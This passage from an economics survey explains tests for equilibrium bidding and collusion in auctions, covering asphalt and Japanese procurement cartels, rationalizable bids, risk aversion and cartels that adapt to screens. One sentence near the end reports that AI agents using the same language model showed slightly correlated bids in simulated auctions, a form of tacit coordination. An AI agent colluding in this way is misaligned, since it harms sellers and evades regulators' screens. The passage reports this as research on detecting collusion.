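In a contest, for example, each player's chance of winning might be their share of the total effort. If the only rival's effort is 1, raising your effort from 1 to 2 increases your chance from 50% to 67%, but raising it to 3 adds only another 8 percentage points. Because each extra unit of effort adds less, players who try harder must value the prize more, unless extra effort also becomes easier. If it does not, implied valuations rise with effort whatever the players do, so the test can never find a violation.

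The same problem arises in Cournot competition when the observer knows the demand curve, revenue has diminishing returns and marginal costs do not fall as output rises. In this setting, each firm draws a new level of efficiency in every game, and for any output there is a level of efficiency that explains it. In the oil market, by contrast, a country's outputs at different dates could be inconsistent with each other, because Carvajal and colleagues assumed that its cost function stayed the same.

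### Asphalt contracts with and without a cartel

Hsu and colleagues applied the auction test to asphalt paving contracts. In procurement, the lowest bid wins, so a mirror-image formula gives the cost implied by each bid, and this cost must rise with the bid. The data, from Aaltio and colleagues (2025), cover contracts in California, where nobody has found evidence of collusion, and in Sweden and Finland during periods when cartels rigged bids, according to later court rulings.

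The test groups auctions by number of bidders, sometimes combining neighbouring groups. For each place, the table gives the lowest p-value from any group, without and with controls for contract size.

| | Auctions | Lowest p-value | Lowest p-value with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, 1999–2008** | 1,412 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| **Sweden, 1997–2000** | 185 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| **Finland, 1995–2001** | 126 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

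Only the Swedish results are evidence against equilibrium bidding where collusion was found, although Hsu and colleagues describe the results as a whole that way. Even in Sweden, the evidence comes mostly from 67 auctions with five bidders, which gave a p-value of about 0.04 without controls. Since Hsu and colleagues tested five numbers of bidders, the chance of at least one p-value that low could be as high as 20% even if all the bidders were in equilibrium. Auctions with three bidders gave a p-value of 0.07 or 1, depending on how finely the bids were divided.

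The test did not detect the Finnish cartel, although Aaltio and colleagues found that the cartel had changed the distribution of bids more than the Swedish one had. The small number of auctions may explain this. Colluding bidders can also submit losing bids whose implied costs happen to rise, in which case the test would not reject however much data were available.

### Rationalizable bids

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2000), in *Rationalizable Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, drop the requirement that bidders have correct beliefs about their rivals' bids. They assume that bidders expect any positive bid to have some chance of winning, that bidders are certain their rivals are rational and share this expectation, and so on. At level 1, bidders therefore bid less than their valuations, because a bid at or above the valuation could not earn a profit.

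Consider two bidders with valuations drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At level 2, a bidder's most pessimistic belief is that the rival will bid their full valuation. A bid of b would then win with probability b, so a bidder with valuation v could expect to earn v²/4 by bidding v/2. Even a bid b that is certain to win earns only v − b, so a rational bidder will not bid more than v − v²/4, which is 0.75 when v = 1.

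At level 3, the worst a bidder can fear is that the rival will bid up to the level-2 limit. To beat every rival with a valuation of up to t, the bidder must bid t − t²/4. A bidder with a valuation of 1 would then expect to earn t(1 − t + t²/4), which is highest when t is 2/3 and equals 8/27. The limit therefore falls to 1 − 8/27, or about 0.70. In general, if Bₖ(v) is the highest bid at level k,

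Bₖ(v) = v − max over b of (v − b) · P(rival's level-(k − 1) limit ≤ b).

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer use the same recursion for any number of bidders, replacing this probability with the chance that every rival's limit is at or below b.

| Bidder's valuation | Level 1 limit | Level 2 limit | Level 3 limit | Equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| **0.5** | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
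| **1** | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Further rounds change little, and the limit for the highest valuation settles at about 0.69. Bidders with high valuations must shade their bids substantially, but those with low valuations may hardly shade at all. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that this resembles behaviour in experiments, where people with high valuations tend to shade by a larger percentage.

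They also prove that bidders can justify any positive bid below the limit. At level 2, for example, a bidder with a valuation of 1 might bid 0.74 because they expect low-valuation rivals to bid almost their full valuations and no rival to bid more than 0.74. Bidding 0.74 would then earn 0.26 for certain, while a lower bid could earn at most about 0.25.

The reasoning never produces a lower limit on bids, because a bidder who expects a very low bid from the rival only has to beat that bid. The rival might bid so little because they expect an even lower bid, and so on. This chain of beliefs can continue indefinitely because there is always a smaller positive bid.

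The upper limits do not converge to equilibrium either. If they did, a bidder's worst case would be a rival who bids half of their own valuation. A bidder with a valuation of 0.5 could then bid 0.25 and expect to earn at least 0.125. But the bidder might believe that no rival will bid more than 0.37, so that a bid of 0.37 is certain to win and earns 0.13. This belief is allowed because bids below the equilibrium level are rationalizable. In equilibrium, however, a bidder cannot be wrong about the chance of winning with a higher bid.

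The standard result that sellers earn the same average revenue from first-price and second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, also depends on correct beliefs. In the uniform example, both raise 1/3 in equilibrium. Bidders who avoid dominated bids in a second-price auction bid their full valuations whatever they believe, so revenue stays at 1/3. In a first-price auction, rationalizable bidding can raise revenue to 4/9, if everyone bids two thirds of their valuation, or lower it to 1/15, if everyone bids a tenth.

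### What rationalizable bids reveal about valuations

Because rationalizability limits bids only from above, an observer who assumes it can infer a lower bound on a bidder's valuation but no upper bound. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer note that at level 1, the share of valuations at or below any amount cannot exceed the share of bids at or below that amount. At higher levels, the limit on bids depends on the unknown distribution of valuations, so they search over possible distributions.

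Suppose two bidders' bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the observer knows that valuations are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum.

| Assumption | Highest valuation |
|---|---|
| **Level 1** | At least 0.50 |
| **Level 2** | At least 0.67 |
| **Level 3** | At least 0.71 |
| **Rationalizability** | At least 0.72 |
| **Equilibrium** | 1 |

An observer who knows nothing about valuations cannot reject rationalizability from any set of bids, because high enough valuations can explain any bids. When an appraisal or an experimenter provides the valuations, one bid above the limit is enough to reject it. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer also extend the method to auctions with a reserve price and to data that contain only the winning bids.

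They do not recommend replacing equilibrium with rationalizability here, because rationalizability provides so little information about valuations. It can be more informative in other settings. Dekel and Wolinsky (2003) found that when valuations are discrete, such as whole dollars, a form of rationalizability implies tight bounds on bids as the number of bidders grows.

### Mistaken beliefs and risk aversion

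Between these extremes, the observer could allow bidders to hold a particular kind of mistaken belief. The formula for valuations still works if it uses the chance of winning that bidders believe they have. Suppose two bidders each think that doubling a bid quadruples their chance of winning, when it actually only doubles it. A bidder with valuation v then chooses the bid b to maximize (v − b)b², and so bids two thirds of v instead of the half that would be best with correct beliefs.

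An observer who assumed that bidders' beliefs were correct would not notice the mistake. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bids are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3. The formula gives implied valuations of 2b, which rise with the bids, so the bids pass the test for equilibrium. But the implied valuations run from 0 to 1.33, each a third too high. The bids are also rationalizable, because two thirds of a valuation is always below the upper limit on rationalizable bids.

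Risk aversion can produce the same bids in equilibrium. A risk-averse bidder bids more, giving up some average profit for a better chance of winning. If a profit of x gives a utility of √x, the bidder maximizes √(v − b) × b, which again means bidding two thirds of their valuation. An observer who knew the valuations but assumed that bidders were risk neutral would wrongly conclude that the bidders were not in equilibrium.

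Data from auctions with different numbers of bidders can help. With three bidders and the same utility, the equilibrium bid is four fifths of the valuation. An observer who assumed risk neutrality would calculate valuations of up to 1.2 with three bidders, compared with 1.33 with two. If the number of bidders does not affect their valuations, the two maximums should be equal, so the observer can reject equilibrium with risk-neutral bidders.

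This comparison can fail if people learn something about their valuations before deciding whether to bid. More competition may discourage those with low valuations, which changes the distribution of valuations among those who do bid. Chen, Gentry and colleagues (2025) model this decision in *Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders*. They show that risk neutrality can still be tested without assuming a functional form if the number of potential bidders varies and does not affect the distribution of valuations before entry. But their test assumes equilibrium, so mistaken beliefs that change with the number of rivals could also lead to rejecting risk neutrality.

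Chen and colleagues cite several studies that found signs of risk aversion even among firms. In US Forest Service timber auctions, for example, Athey and Levin (2001) found that firms spread their risk across tree species when bidding. Kong (2020) found that risk aversion can explain why first-price and ascending auctions of oil and gas leases in New Mexico raised different amounts. Chen and colleagues suggest that firms bid as if risk averse because the employees who prepare the bids are risk averse.

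### Laboratory auctions with known valuations

In laboratory auctions, researchers assign the bidders' valuations, so they can compare them with valuations estimated from the bids alone. Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005) did this for auctions in which all bidders drew their valuations from the same distribution. According to *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?* (Chernomaz and Yoshimoto, 2014), an equilibrium model with risk-averse bidders recovered the distribution of valuations reasonably well.

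Chernomaz and Yoshimoto ran a similar check on auctions with unequal bidders. Students in groups of three received valuations between $0 and $18.75 and bid against each other. Two of them then became partners, sharing the higher of their two valuations, and everyone bid again. Most valuations stayed the same while the competition changed, so differences between a student's bids helped to reveal their attitude to risk.

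Assuming risk neutrality made the estimated valuations too high, as in the example of bidding two thirds. When Chernomaz and Yoshimoto allowed flexibly for risk aversion, the estimated valuations did not differ significantly from the assigned ones. The samples were fairly small, so the test could have missed moderate errors. Some of the estimated risk aversion may also reflect mistaken beliefs that made bidders too aggressive.

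Other experiments suggest that risk aversion is not the whole explanation. Füllbrunn reports that bids averaged above the risk-neutral equilibrium with few bidders but below it with many, and risk aversion can explain only the overbidding. Among subjects with high valuations, the average bid as a share of valuation did not differ from the risk-neutral prediction. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, explored whether the level-k model could explain overbidding without assuming risk aversion or equilibrium.

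### Testing individual bidders without assuming their attitude to risk

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Equilibrium play in first price auctions*, developed a test that allows any attitude to risk. They ask whether a single utility function can make all of a person's bids best responses to the actual distribution of rival bids. Let H(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins, and let vₜ be the person's valuation in round t. A winning bid of bₜ leaves a profit of xₜ = vₜ − bₜ, which has some unknown utility Uₜ. The person could instead have bid enough to leave the profit from another round s, so for every pair of rounds,

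H(vₜ − xₜ)Uₜ ≥ H(vₜ − xₛ)Uₛ.

Cherchye and colleagues prove that, as in Afriat's theorem, a suitable utility function exists if and only if some positive numbers Uₜ satisfy all these inequalities.

For example, suppose a bid of b wins with probability b/50, up to a maximum of 1. Someone bids 20 when their valuation is 60, and 50 when it is 80.

| Valuation | Bid chosen | Profit if it wins | Chance of winning | Alternative bid | Profit if it wins | Chance of winning |
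|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60** | 20 | 40 | 40% | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| **80** | 50 | 30 | 100% | 40 | 40 | 80% |

The first choice implies that a profit of 40 has at least 1.5 times the utility of a profit of 30, while the second implies at most 1.25 times, so no attitude to risk can explain both bids.

The observer must know the valuations to find such a contradiction. Otherwise, the observer could suppose that each valuation was exactly 5 more than the bid, so that the person always aimed for a profit of 5. That makes sense if the person badly wanted to earn 5 and did not care about earning more. In the field, the test based on rising implied valuations therefore depends on an assumption about bidders' attitudes to risk, usually that they are risk neutral.

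Cherchye and colleagues applied their test to an experiment by Neugebauer and Perote (2008), in which 28 people each played 50 rounds of a seven-bidder auction. Subjects received no feedback between rounds, so they could not respond to wins, losses or rivals' bids. Cherchye and colleagues tested ten rounds at a time and compared the subjects with simulated bidders who bid a random amount between zero and their valuation. The last column uses a stricter critical value, chosen so that only 5% of the random bidders pass.

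| Rounds | Subjects who passed | Random bidders who passed | Subjects who passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–10** | 50% | 40% | 21% |
| **11–20** | 93% | 45% | 29% |
| **21–30** | 79% | 44% | 57% |
| **31–40** | 71% | 55% | 50% |
| **41–50** | 86% | 46% | 57% |

Cherchye and colleagues see strong support for equilibrium in these results. The subjects did much better than random bidders, and more of them passed the stricter test in later rounds, so practice seems to have helped even without feedback. But almost half of the random bidders also pass the standard test, and about half of the subjects still failed the stricter one in the last 30 rounds. Some of the subjects who failed may have been best-responding, because Cherchye and colleagues chose the stricter critical value to catch random bidders, not to limit false rejections.

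Risk aversion cannot explain the bids of every subject whom the test did not reject. It implies that a person bids more when their valuation is higher, but only about half of these subjects did so. The others' bids fit some utility function, but not a risk-averse one. An observer who saw only their bids and assumed that a higher bid always means a higher valuation would make mistakes about their valuations.

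## Procurement auctions: testing for competitive bidding

Governments often buy roads and bridges through first-price auctions in which the lowest bid wins. The buyer wants to know whether the firms are competing but does not know their costs, which differ from project to project. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) developed tests that allow costs to change in any way between auctions and make very few assumptions about what firms know. They call a bid competitive if it maximizes the firm's expected profit from that auction alone, given the firm's information and how its rivals bid.

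### Missing bids in Japan

Chassang and colleagues studied two sets of Japanese auctions for public works. Municipalities held the first set, and a national ministry held the second.

| | City auctions | National auctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | 2004–2018 | 2001–2006 |
| **Auctions** | 7,111 | 78,272 |
| **Average number of bidders** | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| **Average lowest bid, as a share of the reserve price** | 94% | 97% |
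| **Bids that were the lowest** | 16.3% | 10.8% |
| **Bids that would have been the lowest if 2% lower** | 56.9% | 33.2% |

The gap between a bid and the lowest rival bid is often small but very rarely close to zero. Winning bids tend to be isolated, with few of the losing bids one would expect just above them.

Round-number bidding does not explain the shortage of close bids. It would leave gaps throughout the range of bids, but the shortage disappeared when Chassang and colleagues removed the lowest bid from each auction and compared the others. In the national data, the shortage was also much weaker among bids below 80% of the reserve price, where collusion is less likely because its purpose is to raise prices. Renegotiation does not explain the pattern either. The government pays for any extra work in proportion to the original bid, so a slightly higher bid would still have been profitable.

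### Why a higher bid would pay

Suppose a firm bids 100 and expects to win with probability 0.25, while a bid of 101 would win with probability 0.249. If the work costs c, raising the bid to 101 changes the firm's expected profit by

0.249(101 − c) − 0.25(100 − c) = 0.149 + 0.001c.

This is positive for every cost that is not negative, so the bid of 100 cannot be competitive.

More generally, let D(b) be the firm's own estimate of its chance of winning with a bid of b. If b is competitive, then for any higher bid b′,

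bD(b) − b′D(b′) ≥ c[D(b) − D(b′)] ≥ 0.

Raising a bid by 1% must therefore reduce the chance of winning by about 1% or more, in this case from 25% to at most 24.75%. If almost no losing bids lie just above the winning bid, the chance hardly falls.

This argument holds whatever information the firm used to estimate its chances, whether it knows its rivals' costs exactly or is unsure even of its own. It does require that costs not be negative. When bidders are buying something, there is no similar limit on how much they value it, and a bidder with a very high valuation may prefer not to risk losing for a small saving.

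### Averaging over changing conditions

The observer does not know what a firm believed in any one auction. But if the inequality holds in every auction, it also holds for the firm's average beliefs. In equilibrium, those beliefs are right on average, so the observer can estimate them by counting how often the firm's bid was the lowest and how often a bid 1% higher would still have been the lowest.

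The auctions do not have to be alike, because the differences between a firm's estimated chances and what happened average out over many auctions, even if costs, rivals and information keep changing. Chassang and colleagues prove that with 10,000 bids and at most ten bidders per auction, the observed share differs from the average belief by more than 10 percentage points at most 1.3% of the time. This bound is very conservative, so in practice they use a closer approximation for large samples.

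The observer must choose the auctions using only facts the firm knew before it bid, such as the project type or its own bid. If the sample included only auctions the firm won, its success rate would be 100%, even if it had expected to win only a quarter of the time.

The method also relies on firms having correct beliefs on average. Missing bids are therefore evidence against equilibrium, but they do not show that firms failed to act sensibly on their beliefs.

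### How many bids can be competitive

Cartels often include only some firms or operate only some of the time, so Chassang and colleagues calculate the largest share of bids that could be competitive. Suppose the firm in the example wins 25% of auctions and would still win 24.9% if it bid 1% more. It may have been certain to win 14.9% of the auctions at either price. In the remaining auctions, bidding 1% more would reduce its wins from 10.1% to 10% of all auctions, a fall of about 1%, which is consistent with competition. At most 85.1% of its bids can therefore be competitive.

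This limit allows any cost of zero or more. A regulator may be confident that firms' markups, the percentages by which their bids exceed their costs, are at most 50%. Costs are then at least two thirds of the bid, which makes it more attractive to bid higher and win slightly less often, so the limit falls to 78%.

Ruling out a profitable cut in the bid puts a lower bound on the firm's cost. Suppose a bid of 100 wins with probability 0.25, a bid of 98 would win with probability 0.65, and a bid of 101 would win with probability 0.24. The firm would expect to earn more by bidding 98 unless its cost is at least 96.75, and more by bidding 101 unless its cost is at most 76. No cost satisfies both conditions.

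Competition can still explain these probabilities, however, if they are only averages over many auctions. The firm might have known that it would win a quarter of the auctions by bidding 100, and had no costs in those. It might also have known that it could win another 40% only by cutting its bid to 98, but had costs of 100 in those. It would then have had no reason to change any of its bids.

To rule out such extreme explanations, the regulator can also set a minimum markup. With a minimum of 2.5%, costs cannot exceed 97.6. Neither the cut nor the rise is then enough on its own to reject competition in this example, but together they imply that at most 73% of the bids are competitive. For the other bids, the firm would have passed up a sure profit by not bidding 98.

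Chassang and colleagues find such limits with a linear program, which searches for the mixture of beliefs that makes as many bids as possible competitive while matching the observed averages within sampling error. The limits are not sharp, because the program does not check the averages separately for every combination of firm, bid and cost. A supplement to the paper shows that if all the bids passed that stricter test in a large enough sample, they would approximately form a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

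### Results for cities and firms

Chassang and colleagues first applied the method to auctions in the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion before October 2009. A bid 0.08% higher would have won almost as often, and a bid 2% lower would have won 66% of the time instead of 23%. The table gives upper limits on the share of competitive bids, at the 95% confidence level.

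| Alternatives considered | Largest competitive share |
|---|---|
| **Raising the bid by 0.08%** | 87% |
| **Raising it, or cutting it just enough to break ties** | 86% |
| **Both of these, or cutting it by 2%, with markups of at least 2.5%** | 40% |

The first limit is lower than it may seem, because this comparison could never bring it below 77%. Only a winning bid can show that a firm should have asked for more, and the success rate is 23%.

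The last limit depends on the minimum markup. Earlier studies of highway auctions estimated markups of 0.1% to 24% in Michigan and 2.9% to 26% in California, so a minimum of 2.5% is plausible but may be too high for some contracts. Chassang and colleagues point out that preparing a bid is expensive, which would discourage firms from bidding for contracts with almost no profit.

They then tested the 30 firms in each data set that bid most often, again assuming markups of at least 2.5%. The limit was below 100% for 18 of the city firms and 24 of the national ones. If every firm had been competing, at most one or two firms in each group should have fallen below 100% by chance. The lowest limit was 86% among the city firms and 71% among the national firms.

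In the national auctions, the reserve price is secret, and firms bid again if nobody meets it. A lower first bid can then affect later rounds by changing what rivals learn. Chassang and colleagues allow for this effect by assuming that it would reduce the firm's expected profit from those rounds by at most half.

### Before and after investigations

Japan's competition authority accused four groups of firms in the national data of rigging bids. They made traffic signs, bridges, floodgates and prestressed concrete. After the investigations began, the shortage of close losing bids disappeared in every group except prestressed concrete. The concrete firms at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

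The bounds also changed in the expected direction. Chassang and colleagues left out the bridge builders, who made only 58 bids after the investigation. In the other three groups, the largest possible share of competitive bids was higher after the investigation than before. In the city auctions, this share was also lower among bids of at least 90% of the reserve price than among bids below that level.

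These comparisons suggest that the test responds to collusion, but the results for individual groups are less certain. At the 90% confidence level, the floodgate and concrete firms still appeared noncompetitive after the investigation. When Chassang and colleagues considered raising bids by 0.2% instead of 0.1%, only the concrete firms still appeared noncompetitive. The small sample of later floodgate auctions had no losing bids within 0.1% of the winning bid, which may have been chance.

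### Comparing firms with one another

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding between Competition and Collusion*, instead test two conditions that competing firms should satisfy. The first is conditional independence. Once the researcher accounts for public information about costs, such as each firm's distance from the site, one firm's bid should not help predict another's.

The second condition is exchangeability, which means that bidding strategies depend on firms' characteristics, not their identities. If two firms swapped locations and all other relevant characteristics, they should swap bidding strategies too. A firm that bids more aggressively when most of its rivals are close to the site, but ignores the location of one particular rival, may be colluding with that rival.

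These conditions assume that each firm knows its own cost, that costs are independent given the public information, and that the researcher has recorded all the relevant differences. An unrecorded factor that affects every firm, such as rocky ground, can therefore make competitive bids look collusive. It can also mislead de Paula and Tang's test, which is based on correlated actions. The deviation tests avoid this problem because a competitive firm satisfies their inequalities on every kind of ground, so the inequalities still hold when averaged across them. Like the conditions above, the asphalt-paving test required firms' costs to be independent.

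Chassang and colleagues acknowledge that their weaker assumptions reduce the test's power. The test's results can also differ from those of simpler screens. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2018) divide the gap between the two lowest bids by the spread of the losing bids and treat auctions with a ratio above 1 as suspicious. The Swiss competition authority relied partly on this screen to open an investigation that led to sanctions against eight firms. In the Japanese data, all but one of the 60 most active firms had a ratio above 1 in more than half of their auctions. Chassang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a firm's share of such auctions and their own bounds. They suggest this is partly because the Swiss screen captures only the gains from raising a bid, not those from cutting it.

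### Mistakes and future contracts

A firm can fail the deviation tests without colluding, for example because it misjudges its rivals. Chassang and colleagues think mistakes are unlikely to explain their results, since the firms had many chances to learn and could have gained a lot by bidding lower. Random errors, as in quantal response equilibrium, would also tend to fill the gap above the winning bid.

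The tests also assume that winning one contract does not affect a firm's profits from later ones. If a contract ties up equipment that the firm could use elsewhere, the contract's true cost is higher than it appears. The higher cost makes raising a bid even more attractive, so it cannot explain missing bids, but it could explain why a firm does not cut its bid.

If firms instead gain useful experience from a contract, its true cost is lower and could be negative. In the first example, though, the firm would prefer bidding 100 to bidding 101 only if its cost were below −149, which means the future benefits of winning would have to exceed the cost of the work by about one and a half times the contract price. Neither explanation accounts for both patterns in the data, but each might matter in different auctions.

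Cartels often take turns winning or let the current contractor win again, but cost differences can produce the same patterns among competing firms. To separate the two explanations, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. The two groups should be similar, so if the narrow winners are much more often the current contractors, cost differences are unlikely to be the reason. The test needs many close bids, so it is most useful where missing bids are not a problem.

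### Cartels that adapt

Firms that know how a regulator tests their bids can change how they bid. Colluding firms could fill the gap just above the winning bid by placing more losing bids there. But each loser could then have won by bidding slightly less, so these bids may fail the test of whether a firm could have profited by lowering its bid. Firms may have created the gap in response to earlier scrutiny, since regulators already treated tied and nearly tied bids as suspicious.

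Testing could even help a cartel. Suppose a regulator fines every firm in an industry when the industry's bids look suspicious. The cartel can then threaten to bid suspiciously if any member undercuts the agreed price. The fine makes this threat more severe, which might hold together a cartel that would otherwise collapse.

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Regulation*, show that a regulator can avoid this by using safe tests on individual firms. A safe test is one that a competitive firm is certain to pass, given unlimited data, whatever information the firms have. Any firm can therefore avoid a penalty by bidding competitively from now on, even if its rivals are trying to punish it. If the penalty is large enough, every firm will make sure to pass. The cartel then cannot use the penalty as a threat, so the test makes no new collusive schemes workable, and it rules out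 some that worked before. Ortner and the same co-authors extended this theory in *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (2020).

The theory guarantees that safe tests do not make collusion easier, but they may not end it. Kawai and Nakabayashi tracked firms after an intervention against bid rigging and compared them with a control group. The firms changed their bids, and a test meant to detect bid rigging no longer rejected competition. Kawai and Nakabayashi nevertheless found evidence that the firms were still colluding and had learned to hide it.

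### Coordination that one bidder's record cannot reveal

How much a cartel can hide depends on what data the regulator examines. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, consider auctions in which the highest bid wins. Suppose two bidders each make bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest bid averages 2/3 if their bids are independent, but only 1/2 if they always bid the same amount, which loses the seller a quarter of the revenue. Each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases.

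A test that uses only one bidder's history therefore cannot distinguish coordination from independent bidding. If it wrongly rejects competition 5% of the time when bidders are independent, it will also reject 5% of the time when they coordinate, however much data the regulator collects. This holds only if the shared part of their bids is drawn independently for each auction. If it persisted from one auction to the next, each bidder's own record would show a pattern over time.

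Bidders might coordinate in this way without communicating. In simulated auctions, Xu and colleagues found that the unexplained parts of two AI agents' bids had a small average correlation of 0.053 when the agents used the same language model, and almost none when they used different models.

The result does not apply to the Japanese tests because they compare a firm's bids with those of its rivals, even when they examine one firm at a time. In simulations, Xu and colleagues could also reliably detect strong coordination by comparing pairs of bidders. But, as with tests of conditional independence, honest bidders' bids may be correlated because they respond to the same hidden information. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and found that the bids were already closely correlated. To limit false alarms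 to 5%, a test had to ignore correlations below a threshold of between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how they measured ordinary behaviour, and more data would not lower that threshold.
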